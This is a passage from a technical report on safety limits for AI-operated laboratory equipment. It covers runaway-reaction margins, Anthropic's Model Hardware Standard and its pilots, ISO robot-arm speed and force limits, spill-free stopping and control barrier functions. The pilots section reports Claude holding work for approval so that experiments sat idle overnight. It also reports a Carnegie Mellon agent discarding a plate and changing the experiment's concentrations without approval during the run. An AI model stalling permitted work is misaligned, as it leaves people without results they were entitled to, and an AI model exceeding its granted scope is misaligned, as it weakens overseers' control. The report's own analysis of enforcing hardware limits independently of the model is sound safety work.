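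In the halfway failure, the flask might take four minutes to warm from 60 to 70 °C. The pump would add another 10% of B in that time, and the final temperature would be about 110 °C instead of 98 °C. A coolant flow switch could stop the pump sooner, but the temperature trip is still worth having because it also responds to heating faults that a flow switch cannot detect.

Pressure relief acts after the temperature has already gone too high. A common device is a rupture disc, a thin membrane that bursts at a known pressure and lets gas escape before the vessel breaks. It needs no electricity or software. If solvent is boiling, the escaping vapour also carries heat away. But an opening wide enough for solvent vapour may be far too narrow for the gas from a fast decomposition, which can also push foam and liquid into the vent. The outlet has to lead somewhere safe, since the gas may be toxic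 or flammable.

Limiting the quantity of material can be stronger than any of these controls, because it reduces the harm even if all of them fail. One gram of the mixture can release 240 J, which would warm a 100-gram aluminium block by less than 3 K. A kilogram can release a thousand times as much, and a large vessel also loses heat more slowly for its size. The feed syringe can impose a physical limit. If it holds slightly less than half of B's full dose, the pump could empty it at once and the MTSR would still be about 120 °C. Someone would have to refill it after the first half had reacted, which takes time and makes the run less autonomous.

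A quantity limit has to cover everything that could react together. A rack of 96 vials with one gram in each holds 96 grams, and a fire under the rack would heat all of it. Keeping quantities small is also weak protection against very toxic substances, because even a few milligrams may be dangerous.

### Where the limits hold, and which layer enforces them

The numbers for the flask apply only to one mixture in one piece of equipment. If a chemist switched to a solvent with a heat capacity of 1.6 kJ per kilogram per degree instead of 2, the adiabatic temperature rise would increase to 150 K and the accumulation limit would fall to 40%. The operational design domain therefore has to specify the solvent, the concentrations of A and B, the flask and jacket, the range of fill volumes, and the lowest acceptable stirrer speed and coolant flow. It should also state whether anyone may reach into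 the fume hood during the feed. If so, the arm also needs limits on distance and contact force.

*Safe-SDL* borrows the term "operational design domain" from SAE J3016, a standard for automated vehicles, and treats the domain and the set of constraints as the same thing. It is better to keep them separate, because a controller can't check every condition during a run. It can check the temperature every second, but it usually can't check the concentration of a chemical once the run has started, so someone has to confirm that beforehand.

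Each limit then needs a layer that can enforce it. One reasonable arrangement for the flask is:

| Limit | Where to enforce it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the listed reagents and solvent | Check before the robot program starts | Needs the laboratory's records |
| Feed lasts at least 40 minutes | Check before the program starts, and a maximum rate in the pump | Catches a wrong number even if one check fails |
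| Temperature and accumulation together, c₅ | Low-level controller connected to the balance, jacket and pump | Needs several live readings |
| No feed without stirring and coolant flow | Wired interlock on the feed valve | Has to work if the software stops |
| Less than half the dose available at once | Size of the syringe | Needs no sensor or software |

*Safe-SDL* similarly proposes placing a small, trusted "Safety Kernel" between the planner and the hardware to check the constraints and authorise each action. Below it, the execution layer runs on dedicated hardware with verified firmware and rejects commands that break its own limits. *Safe-SDL* argues that no single failure could then cause physical harm without getting through several independent layers. This claim is too strong, because the layers can all rely on the same wrong number. If the true decomposition limit were 110 °C instead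 of the assumed 140 °C, every layer could work correctly and still let the flask's contents decompose.

### Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard

Someone also has to write these limits in a form software can use. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a shared specification for AI agents that operate physical devices. MHS began as a collaboration with HHMI Janelia Research Campus, a biology research centre, and works with models from any developer.

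The main component is a driver, software that translates between a computer and a device. It provides simple operations, such as reading or setting a temperature, and lets agents find the device on a network. An agent can send commands through the Model Context Protocol (Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools), a command line or code. For long or fast tasks, the agent can write a program that chains driver commands and runs without the model.

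The driver stores information about the device as tags in ordinary language. A tag might give the weight of a robot arm, which the agent needs to know to move the arm safely but may not find in the arm's code. Users can write the tags themselves or have an agent interview them about the equipment. The driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device measures, what the agent can adjust and, according to Anthropic, what safety limits "will be enforced".

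A reference file alone would protect no better than a prompt, so the protection depends on whether the driver also refuses commands that break the limit. The clearest statement on this is in *Holding the Light* (2026) by QuEra, a quantum-computer company that tested MHS on a laser system. QuEra writes that the standard enforces each device's declared limits, interlocks and emergency stops "at the hardware interface, independent of the model".

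Accounts from two other partners are consistent with this. MBF Bioscience is building an MHS driver for its microscope software, ScanImage, and says the driver checks the whole configuration before preparing the microscope to record. Only a few settings can change during a run, and an emergency stop reaches the hardware without waiting behind other commands. MBF was still testing the driver and had not released it. According to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, Janelia scientist Virginie Ruetten reports that MHS enforces limits on the device itself, so an agent cannot accidentally bleach a sample with too much laser power.

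On this evidence, the driver enforces the declared limits as well as telling the agent about them. But the evidence comes from Anthropic and its partners, and outsiders could not inspect the design. noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a technical review, found no public specification, written security model or set of conformance tests as of 29 August. QuEra (2026) also writes in a press release that agents operate within the declared limits "by default", which leaves open whether someone can turn the limits off.

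It is also unclear how a sentence in a tag becomes a check in the driver. "Never exceed 70 °C" gives a number that a program could compare with each command, but the limit could apply to either the plate or the liquid. "Move slowly when the plate is full" has no number and requires a sensor to detect whether the plate is full. Unless someone turns such a sentence into a constraint, it is only advice to the agent.

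### Who is responsible for a wrong value

Anthropic's announcement describes how users can enter the information but does not say who is responsible for mistakes in it. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* notes that the company had not announced a governance model for the standard. In practice, a manufacturer is best placed to declare what its hot plate can withstand, but the laboratory has to declare the limits for its mixture, because a driver that correctly enforces the manufacturer's 300 °C limit would still let the flask of A and B decompose.

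The interview option needs particular care. An agent may ask good questions and save hours of typing, but if it records 700 °C instead of 70 °C, the driver may enforce the wrong limit. A second person should compare each value with the calculation or manual it came from, then send a command just above the limit to confirm that the driver rejects it.

A safety envelope also depends on who can access the driver, because anyone who can edit the driver can probably edit the limits. Without a log, the laboratory may not find out who changed a value. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) points out that the MHS announcement does not detail authentication, user permissions, protection of the driver against tampering, or logs of what agents do.

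In Europe, the author of such a file may also have legal duties. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers safety functions based on AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* suggests that a file limiting an arm's speed and angles performs a safety function, so the file may be a regulated safety component. For some high-risk categories, manufacturers could not simply declare that they comply. No regulator's ruling yet supports the outlet's reading. An ordinary fixed speed limit may also fall outside the AI provisions, even when an AI agent sends the commands.

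### What the pilots measured

In the most direct safety test, Carnegie Mellon University researchers connected a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras across three computers, then created six faults. noze lists these as a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved.

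This is encouraging, but all the faults concerned whether the equipment was present, correctly placed and ready. None involved an excessive value, such as a request for 300 °C, so the test gives little evidence about numerical limits. A more useful test would send values just inside and just outside each limit through all three of the standard's control routes, including code written by the agent.

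In a pilot, QuEra gave Claude control of about $700,000 of equipment and asked it to develop software that could recover a laser after it lost its exact frequency. The finished program recovered the laser in 695 of 700 trials, with 100 trials for each of seven kinds of disturbance. The hardest cases took 10 to 14 seconds, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for an expert. QuEra attributes the five failures to one condition in the test equipment, and the program did not report success in any of them. The laser also lost its frequency on its own 43 times during the pilot, and the program recovered it each time.

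The 99.3% figure measures how well the recovery program worked in trials where the language model was not running. QuEra's account does not report how many commands the declared limits blocked, so it provides little evidence of how well MHS would contain a bad command.

In a second task, Claude adjusted twelve settings to reduce the laser's noise. QuEra describes about 12,500 evaluations inside a "hard safety envelope", in which the system detected and reversed every setting that made the laser lose its lock. None of the evaluations caused the laser to jump to a different operating mode. Trying a setting and undoing it is sensible when the worst likely result is a few seconds without a working laser. It would be wrong for the flask, because nobody can undo adding B.

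According to noze, Claude often waited for a person to approve actions it judged slightly risky, so some experiments sat idle all night. QuEra preferred this to an agent with too little caution. Well-tested limits in the driver could reduce these delays, since staff could approve a range of settings in advance.

The suitable value for a limit can depend heavily on the material. In a pilot by the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude looked for good pipetting speeds for two liquids and settled on about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for a solution of the protein bovine serum albumin. Genentech's experts considered both reasonable for their equipment. A single limit of 140 would be within the pipette's physical capability but would permit about fourteen times the suitable speed for the protein solution.

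When bubbles formed in a viscous sample, Claude tried again in the same well with different settings, which made more bubbles. The researchers had to explain that the cause was physical and tell Claude to move to a clean well and mix less. A limit on the device might not have stopped this, because each attempt could have been within the pipette's normal range. A limit of one retry per well might have, but someone would first have had to identify repeated pipetting as a hazard to the sample.

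Carnegie Mellon's agent also changed the experiment itself. It was measuring how a dye's signal changed with concentration, and the first curve was too poor to use, so it discarded the plate and started a new one with the highest concentration reduced from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre. Nobody approved the change during the run, although the team had designed the workflow to allow it. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that permission to operate an instrument is different from permission to use up samples or change the experiment. The laboratory could also set limits on sample use and experimental changes in the envelope, for instance by allowing one replacement plate and a fixed range of concentrations.

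None of the reported pilots involved a reaction that could overheat the way the flask could. The accumulation limit would be awkward to declare in MHS as Anthropic describes it, because the reference file covers one device at a time. The pump's driver can cap the feed rate and the heater's driver can cap the temperature, but c₅ also depends on the weight of the B bottle, the heat leaving through the jacket and the adiabatic temperature rise of that mixture. A laboratory would have to put that constraint in a controller that reads all the devices and can close the feed valve itself.

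## Limits on the speed, distance and force of robot arms

Manufacturers can build many limits into a robot arm because it can hurt people in much the same ways in any building, mostly by hitting, crushing or cutting them. The limits for a flask, by contrast, depend on its contents. The International Organization for Standardization also has a detailed standard for installing arms, ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), which covers laboratories, but the installer still has to choose most of the values for the limits.

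| Limit | What the controller checks | What it can miss in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Joint range | The angle of each joint | A new instrument within the arm's normal reach |
| Tool speed | The speed of one chosen point on the tool | A long pipette whose tip moves faster than that point |
| Force | The estimated push against an obstacle | A vial that topples at a very light touch |
| Power | Force multiplied by speed | A slow, hard squeeze |
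| Stopping time and distance | Whether the arm could stop soon enough from its present speed | Liquid thrown out by the stop itself |
| Virtual wall | Whether the arm and tool stay on the permitted side of a boundary set in software | A centrifuge that someone has moved |

A virtual wall is reliable only if the map it is based on is accurate. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) represent a laboratory's furniture and instruments as simple shapes with safety distances around them. A detailed model would take too long to process, because the arm's control loop runs a thousand times a second. The researchers placed each object in the model by hand and planned to update the model later from live camera images. Without such updates, moving a centrifuge 20 cm along the bench can leave it outside the virtual wall meant to keep the arm away from it.

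### Ordinary settings and safety functions

A speed limit written into a robot program, such as "maximum speed 250 mm/s", is an ordinary software setting, so an AI planner that writes the program also sets the limit. A later line in the program can raise the limit, and a fault in the motion software can make the arm exceed it.

A safety-rated speed limit works separately from the robot program. In a typical design, two processors each calculate the arm's speed from its joint sensors. If either result is above the limit or the two disagree, the safety circuit stops the arm. The limit is stored in a protected configuration that the program cannot change. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s among the mandatory safety functions in ISO 10218-2, along with emergency and protective stops. Each function has a default reliability rating,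 which designers can change only after a more thorough risk assessment.

A speed cap in a device driver, such as those in Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, is an ordinary setting unless someone has designed and assessed it as a safety function. A laboratory could still benefit from the cap by setting it at 200 mm/s, below a safety-rated limit of 250 mm/s. The driver would reject most bad commands without halting the experiment, and the safety function would act if the driver failed.

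The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for manufacturers, also has a class for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard on a reasonable assessment. According to IBF Solutions, the controls of these robots usually need a lower reliability rating. Some small laboratory arms may qualify, but the class doesn't account for what the robot carries, and a weak arm can still drop a bottle of acid.

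### Ways of stopping

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button, while a sensor or safety function triggers a protective stop, for example when someone walks too close. The 2025 standards also require a normal stop for routine uses such as the end of a shift, partly so that staff do not use the emergency button for them. IBF Solutions notes that a normal stop should not release the load unintentionally, which is important if the robot is holding an open flask.

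Engineers also classify stops by what happens to the motors' power:

- **Category 0** cuts the power at once, and brakes halt the joints. This works even if the motion software has failed, but nothing controls the arm's path as it stops.
- **Category 1** uses the motors to bring the arm to rest and then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** also uses the motors, but leaves them powered so that they hold the arm in position. A safety function has to check that the arm stays still.

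An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 1 is usually better for an arm that carries liquid because the controller can plan the braking. None of the three stop categories makes the rest of the experiment safe, because an arm can stop while holding a vial over a hot plate.

### Keeping a distance from people

Speed and separation monitoring lets an arm move quickly when people are far away, and slows or stops it as they approach. The arm usually cannot detect people at a distance, so external observer systems, often laser scanners or cameras, detect them instead. Marvel and Norcross (2016) describe such systems in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*.

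The arm has to come to rest before the person can reach it. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that ISO published in 2016 for robots that share space with people, gives the minimum distance as:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the person at 0.5 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes at a constant rate for 0.3 seconds. The last column shows the same arm at half the speed with the same braking rate.

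| Term | Meaning | At 0.5 m/s | At 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | Distance the person covers while the system reacts and the arm stops | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.40 m |
| Sr | Distance the arm covers while the system reacts | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m | 0.025 m |
| Ss | Braking distance of the arm | 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.075 m | 0.019 m |
| C | How far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m, together with Zd and Zr | 0.20 m |
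| Zd | Error in the person's measured position | included above | included above |
| Zr | Error in the arm's measured position | included above | included above |
| **Sp** | **Minimum distance** | **about 0.97 m** | **about 0.64 m** |

When the arm moves at full speed, the person's movement accounts for two-thirds of the distance. Halving the arm's speed helps mainly because the arm stops in 0.15 seconds instead of 0.3, which gives the person less time to approach. If the arm always took 0.3 seconds to stop, halving its speed would reduce the distance only to 0.90 m.

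Slowing the arm doesn't change the reaction time or the last three terms. At separations below half a metre, the specification also assumes a person moves at 2.0 m/s instead of 1.6 m/s, because a hand can move faster than a person walks. Even a barely moving arm would therefore need about 0.4 m of separation. Using a faster sensor can be more worthwhile than slowing the arm, because at full speed each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.21 m to the required separation.

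ISO 10218-2 now covers the separation distance in a normative annex, which anyone who claims to meet the standard must follow. The standard still cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, which covers where to place protective sensors. Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855* describes a 2024 edition with a revised formula and a minimum distance of 100 mm, so designers should record which edition they used.

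Nearly a metre of clear space is hard to find at many benches, and an arm that stops whenever someone passes will waste a lot of time. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) slowed the arm to a speed at which contact would be acceptable, instead of stopping it. A camera and a neural network located the person's body, and in some versions individual body parts. In a screwing task, this method shortened the work cycle by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment.

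Bricher and Müller call this a feasibility study and stress that the system is not certified. They measured its reaction time by flashing a light bulb and waiting for the arm to slow down. The longest delays came when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken a picture, because most of the processing then had to run twice. They ran this test for five minutes per algorithm, which cannot rule out a longer delay and so does not provide the justified worst-case delay that a safety function needs.

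### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting allows a robot arm to touch a person but keeps the contact gentle enough to avoid injury. Some arms infer contact from changes in motor current and then stop. The arm also has to be moving slowly enough before contact, because the force may peak before the arm can react.

The forces that ISO/TS 15066 permits come largely from research on pain. A team at the University of Mainz pressed slowly on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults to find how much force caused pain. For contact shorter than half a second, the specification permits at least twice the values for slow contact. It also limits pressure, the force divided by the area of contact, because a narrow edge hurts more than a flat surface at the same force.

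Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out how a permitted force becomes a permitted speed. They treat the arm and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring represents soft tissue. At the moment of greatest compression, the two masses move together, and the energy they have lost is stored in the spring:

½ × combined mass × speed² = force² ÷ (2 × stiffness)

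combined mass = (arm mass × body mass) ÷ (arm mass + body mass)

Rearranging gives the highest permitted speed:

speed = permitted force ÷ √(combined mass × stiffness)

The masses here are effective masses, the amounts that take part in the collision. ISO/TS 15066 estimates the arm's effective mass as the load plus half the mass of the arm's moving parts. If the moving parts weigh 16 kg and the gripper and vial weigh 1 kg, the effective mass is 9 kg. For a hand, the specification lists an effective mass of 0.6 kg, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and a limit of 280 newtons for a brief impact. These values give a combined mass of 0.56 kg and a permitted speed of about 1.4 m/s.

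That speed applies only if the hand is free to move away. Zanella and colleagues point out that the formula in ISO/TS 15066 does not treat a trapped hand separately. They recommend replacing the combined mass with the arm's full effective mass, which lowers the permitted speed to 0.34 m/s. If the arm keeps pressing, the limit for sustained contact applies, which is half as high and lowers the speed to 0.17 m/s. Laboratory benches have many places where an arm could trap a hand against an instrument, so these lower speeds often apply.

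A small contact area can reduce the permitted speed further. If the hand can withstand a brief pressure of 400 newtons per square centimetre and an edge of the gripper touches only 0.2 cm² of it, the permitted force is 80 newtons, and the permitted speed for a free hand drops from 1.4 to 0.39 m/s. Changing the gripper can therefore invalidate a speed limit even if the arm and its program stay the same.

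The formula is also only approximate. Half the moving mass is often a cautious estimate of the effective mass, but Zanella and colleagues note that the true value is higher in some positions, which makes the calculated speed too high. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) compared predictions with forces measured in trapped contact. For two arms in one position, a version of the calculation underestimated the force by more than 100 newtons, even though one of those predictions used the arm's total mass, which should have made it too high.

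The formula can also be too strict. In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), researchers covered arms with a soft skin that triggered an emergency stop when pressed. Measured forces stayed acceptable at up to 0.45 m/s, while the specification allowed 0.13 m/s for a trapped hand. Installers should use the formula for a starting value, then measure the force with the actual tool wherever a person could be hit.

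According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO moved the contact limits unchanged from ISO/TS 15066 into an annex of the 2025 standard. The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance and sets no requirements. ISO also stopped using the term "collaborative robot", because only an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, load and task, can be shown to be suitable for working beside people. This change is sensible for laboratories because an arm that moves empty plastic plates needs a different assessment from the same arm with a syringe, and an AI planner may switch between them within an hour.

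According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), most force-limiting methods keep the arm slow even when nobody is near, because they assume contact is always possible. Some designs, like Bricher and Müller's, therefore monitor distance first and limit force only at close range. A controller can also adjust the speed continuously as the distance changes.

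### Glassware and longer tools

Limits that protect a person can be much too high to protect equipment. The sustained limit of 140 newtons for a hand is roughly the weight of 14 kg, and a much smaller force can snap a glass pipette. A force of about 0.03 newtons, applied 6 cm above the bench, topples a free-standing 20-gram vial with a base 2 cm wide. An arm that estimates force from its motor currents is unlikely to detect such a light touch.

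The laboratory therefore needs lower force settings for fragile objects, and enough clearance to keep the arm from touching vials by accident. The gripper also needs its own force limit, because it often has a separate motor and a cap on the arm's force may not limit how hard the fingers squeeze.

Anything the arm holds also adds to the arm's size. Suppose the controller monitors the speed of a point 10 cm from the axis of the wrist, and the wrist turns at 2 radians per second. That point moves at 200 mm/s, under the 250 mm/s limit. If the gripper holds a pipette that extends 15 cm farther, the pipette's tip moves at 500 mm/s. The pipette can also pass through a virtual wall while every monitored part of the arm stays behind the wall.

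The controller should receive the new length and weight each time the arm picks something up. ISO 10218-2 has separate clauses on setting the tool point and the load. Without the weight, the controller may register a half-kilogram bottle as a 5-newton push. If the software can't confirm what the gripper holds, it can use the dimensions of the longest permitted tool and the weight that gives the lowest permitted speed. These conservative values will restrict the arm most in tight spaces.

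### Carrying liquid without spilling it

When an open vessel speeds up or slows down, the liquid's surface tilts. For a level vessel with a steady sideways acceleration a, the angle β satisfies:

tan β = a ÷ g

Here g is 9.81 m/s², the acceleration due to gravity. In a cylinder of radius R, the liquid rises up the wall by R × tan β. If the rim is a height f above the resting surface, the liquid stays in when:

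a ≤ g × f ÷ R

If the acceleration begins abruptly, the liquid swings past its new resting angle, by up to the same amount again. The safe limit is then about half as high:

a ≤ g × f ÷ (2R)

The arm in the separation example brakes from 0.5 m/s in 0.3 seconds, a deceleration of 1.67 m/s². In a beaker with a radius of 40 mm, the liquid would rise about 7 mm under steady braking and up to 14 mm if the braking began suddenly. In a vial with a quarter of the radius, it would rise only a quarter as far. If the vessel also accelerates vertically, the effective gravity is g plus the upward acceleration. This is less than g when a vessel starts to drop, so liquid spills more easily then.

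A robot arm can move liquid faster without spilling if it tilts the vessel with the acceleration. *A Solution to Slosh-free Robot Trajectory Optimization* (2022) describes a way to do this based on a hanging tray. In *Geometric Slosh-Free Tracking for Robotic Manipulators* (2024), a Franka arm carried a cup of water along two looping paths, in 3.75 and 4.5 seconds, without spilling. Tilting takes room, which can be scarce in a fume hood. *Clutter-Aware Spill-Free Liquid Transport via Learned Dynamics* (2024) combines spill prevention with obstacle avoidance. In one of its test scenes, an arm carries a container in a chemistry laboratory without hitting the hood.

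These methods plan the whole movement in advance, so they do not cover an emergency stop. *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026) describes a method for stopping without spilling. The software models the liquid as a pendulum and, 20 times a second, calculates the quickest stop that should keep the surface from tilting past a chosen angle. A faster loop sends the commands to the arm.

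The test used a Franka arm and a cylinder 80 mm across, filled with water to depths of 30, 60 and 100 mm. The permitted angle was 5 degrees, which corresponds to a rise of 3.5 mm. The comparison method smoothed the motion in the same way but had no model of the liquid.

| Stop | Method | Stopping time | Largest angle of the liquid |
|---|---|---|---|
| From about 0.49 m/s | With liquid model | 0.98–1.02 s | 5.0–5.9° |
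| From about 0.49 m/s | Without liquid model | 0.66–0.72 s | 21.3–26.4° |
| From about 0.42 m/s | With liquid model | 0.68–0.70 s | 5.0–6.2° |
| From about 0.42 m/s | Without liquid model | 0.69–0.70 s | 8.3–9.6° |

The liquid model greatly reduced sloshing in both cases, and in the second it added no time. But the angle often slightly exceeded the 5-degree limit, because the software heavily penalizes exceeding the limit but doesn't prevent it. When Hynninen and Kyrki deliberately set the pendulum's length 50% too long, the angle reached 7.7 degrees. A laboratory using this method should leave more free height than the calculation requires.

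The extra 0.3 seconds in the first case also adds 0.48 m to the separation distance required from people nearby, for the person's movement alone. A laboratory could instead carry open vessels slowly. With a 5-degree limit and abrupt braking, the permitted deceleration is about 0.43 m/s², so an arm moving at 0.13 m/s can still stop in 0.3 seconds.

Hynninen and Kyrki's method also assumes that the arm is free to move in any direction while it stops, which is rarely true inside a fume hood. The method needs powered motors, so it cannot work during a category 0 stop. Like any acceleration limit for liquids, it depends on facts such as the vessel's shape, how full it is and whether it has a lid. The arm's own sensors do not provide these facts, so the robot program has to supply them. If they are missing, the controller should treat the vessel as open and nearly full.

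### Needles, heat and corrosive contents

Contact limits are of little use when the arm holds a needle. With the same pressure limit of 400 newtons per square centimetre, a tip with an area of 0.001 cm² would permit a force of 0.4 newtons and, by the formula, a speed of about 2 mm per second. That speed would be misleading, because the limits concern pain from blunt contact and a needle can pierce the skin. The harm may also depend on what the needle contains.

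Heat and corrosive liquids cause a similar problem. A flask at 200 °C can burn someone however slowly the arm moves, and acid can injure someone the arm never touches. ISO 10218-2 excludes the hazards of loads such as acids, bases and molten metals, as well as use in potentially explosive environments, so it doesn't address the hazards of a lot of ordinary chemistry.

On 7 September 2026, the EU listed both parts of ISO 10218 as harmonised standards under its Machinery Directive. According to IBF Solutions, a machine that follows them is presumed to meet the legal safety requirements they cover. An installer cannot rely on that presumption for the danger from a bottle of acid, even if the arm's speed and force are carefully limited.

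For these tasks, the laboratory needs to prevent contact altogether. It can cap vessels before the arm moves them, keep needles inside a guard until they are over the sample, and put the arm in an enclosure with an interlocked door. The door should stay locked until the arm has stopped and any hot or corrosive material is contained.

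## Correcting motion commands with control barrier functions

A virtual wall or a protective stop halts an arm that has gone too far or too fast, which also halts the experiment. A safety filter can prevent many of these interruptions by passing, changing or blocking commands before they reach the hardware. For example, it can slow an arm near an obstacle without restricting it elsewhere. Many filters for robot arms use a control barrier function, which measures how far the system's state is from the edge of a chosen safe set. The filter limits how quickly this function can decrease, so the state never leaves the set.

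### An arm and a glass door

Suppose an arm moves towards the glass door of a fume hood, and d is the distance from the gripper to the glass. The laboratory wants to keep at least 2 cm between them, so the barrier function is:

h = d − 0.02 m

The arm is in the safe set when h is zero or positive. (This is a constraint of the earlier form c ≤ 0 with the sign reversed.) The filter then applies one rule:

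speed towards the door ≤ γh

The engineer chooses the constant γ. With γ at 2 per second and the gripper 0.10 m from the glass, h is 0.08 m and the cap is 0.16 m/s. If the planner requests 0.25 m/s, the filter sends 0.16 m/s. The cap falls as the arm gets closer and reaches zero at 0.02 m from the glass. The rule does not restrict motion away from the door.

These numbers are based on perfect measurements and an immediate response. The sensor might overstate the distance by 5 mm. If the motors respond 50 milliseconds after the measurement, the arm could travel another 12.5 mm at 0.25 m/s before the correction takes effect. Subtracting both margins reduces h to 0.0625 m and the speed cap to 0.125 m/s.

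The filter slows the arm's approach. Without the margins, an unfiltered arm at 0.25 m/s would move from 10 cm to 3 cm from the glass in 0.28 seconds, and the filtered arm would take about 1.04 seconds. Raising γ to 5 would shorten the filtered time to about 0.44 seconds, because the arm could keep its full speed for longer, but it would then have to brake harder.

### The general rule

A real arm has several joints, so the state x and the command u are both lists of numbers. The method assumes that the state changes according to:

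dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f(x) is the change that happens without any command, such as an arm sagging under gravity, and g(x) is the effect of each command. In the door example, x is the distance d, u is the speed towards the door, f is 0 and g is −1. The barrier condition is:

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes under the command u. The gradient ∇h lists how strongly h depends on each part of the state. On the right, α is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. In the door example, α(h) is γh.

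At each update, the filter looks for the permitted command nearest to the planner's:

minimise ‖u − u_planner‖², subject to the barrier condition

This is a quadratic program, which minimises a squared quantity subject to linear constraints. A computer can typically solve one this size in a few milliseconds. If the planner's command already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it unchanged. Suppose the planner's command is 0.25 m/s towards the door and 0.10 m/s along it. The filter reduces the first speed to 0.16 m/s and keeps the second, so the arm stays clear of the glass but leaves the planned line.

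Which safe command is "nearest" also depends on how the change is measured. *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (Morton and Pavone, 2025) shows that a small change in joint speeds can disturb the gripper's motion more than necessary. Its filter therefore weighs changes in the gripper's motion and in the arm's posture separately. If the arm is holding an open flask, a filter without these separate weights might avoid a wall by tilting the flask.

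The mathematics goes back to 1942, when Mitio Nagumo published the conditions under which solutions of a differential equation stay inside a set. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) is an English translation of his German paper. Prajna and Jadbabaie used "barrier certificates" to verify the safety of systems in 2004, and Wieland and Allgöwer extended the idea to systems with a control input in 2007. In 2014, Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada combined it with a quadratic program to control a car's distance from the vehicle ahead. Ames, Xu and colleagues developed the theory and also applied it to lane keeping in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016).

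Some older conditions did not let h decrease anywhere in the safe set, which would have kept the arm from approaching the door. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) summarises the modern condition, which lets h decrease, but more slowly near zero.

### Why the state stays in the safe set

When h is zero, α(h) is also zero, so the condition permits only commands under which h stays the same or increases. The arm can move along the boundary or back from it, but not across it. This is essentially Nagumo's condition. When α(h) is γh, the condition also gives a lower bound at every later time t:

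h(t) ≥ h(0) × e^(−γt)

The right side shrinks by the same fraction every second but never reaches zero, so h stays positive if it starts positive. With γ at 2, an arm that starts 8 cm from the boundary is still at least 1.08 cm away after one second.

The proof depends on a long list of assumptions:

- The arm starts inside the safe set.
- The functions f and g describe the real arm correctly.
- The controller knows the true state, including the position of every obstacle.
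- The function h is smooth, and its gradient is not zero at the boundary.
- Some command that the motors can carry out satisfies the condition in every state the arm can reach.
- The filter's output does not jump abruptly as the state changes. (The technical requirement is local Lipschitz continuity, and Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, give conditions under which the quadratic program meets it.)
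- The filter updates continuously and without delay.
- The motors carry out each command exactly.

The safe set must also exclude harmful states. If the glass door could swing 5 cm towards the arm, a 2 cm boundary could allow a collision even if every assumption on the list held.

When the arm starts outside the set, the same condition drives it back toward the set. At 1.5 cm from the glass, h is −0.005 m, and the arm must retreat at 0.01 m/s or faster. This is often useful, but the filter can also move an arm that the planner commanded to stay still.

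### Safe for some commands or for all

The proof guarantees that the arm stays in the set only while the filter is working. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a set is control invariant if, at every point on its boundary, at least one available command keeps the state inside. Other commands may still take it out. An arm 3 cm from the glass is in such a set because it can stop. If the filter had crashed, though, a request to move toward the glass at 0.25 m/s would take the arm past the 2 cm boundary in 0.04 seconds.

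Some safe sets are impossible for the robot to leave, whatever command it receives. If an arm's base is bolted down too far from the door for the arm to reach it, no software command can make the arm hit the door. The half-dose syringe for the flask reaction works the same way.

*Safe-SDL* describes its envelope as safe under all permissible control actions, but its equation requires only that one suitable action exist. A laboratory that relied on the description might conclude that the filter was optional.

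### Room to brake

The door example assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. A real arm needs distance to stop, so it can be inside the safe set defined by the 2 cm boundary and already be moving too fast to stop in time. Suppose the gripper is 0.10 m from the glass, moving towards it at 0.5 m/s, and can brake at 1 m/s². The original h is 0.08 m, so this state counts as safe, but the gripper needs 0.125 m to stop and hits the glass at about 0.22 m/s even if it brakes fully.

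The barrier function therefore has to include the stopping distance:

h = d − 0.02 − v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed towards the door and a is the deceleration the arm can always achieve. When the arm moves away, the last term is zero. This h is positive only if the arm can still stop in time, so its safe set is a recoverable set. At 0.10 m from the glass, the set allows speeds up to 0.4 m/s. If the arm carries an open beaker and can brake at only 0.43 m/s² without a spill, the limit is about 0.26 m/s.

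If the filter controls acceleration u instead of speed, the condition becomes:

v × (1 + u/a) ≤ γh

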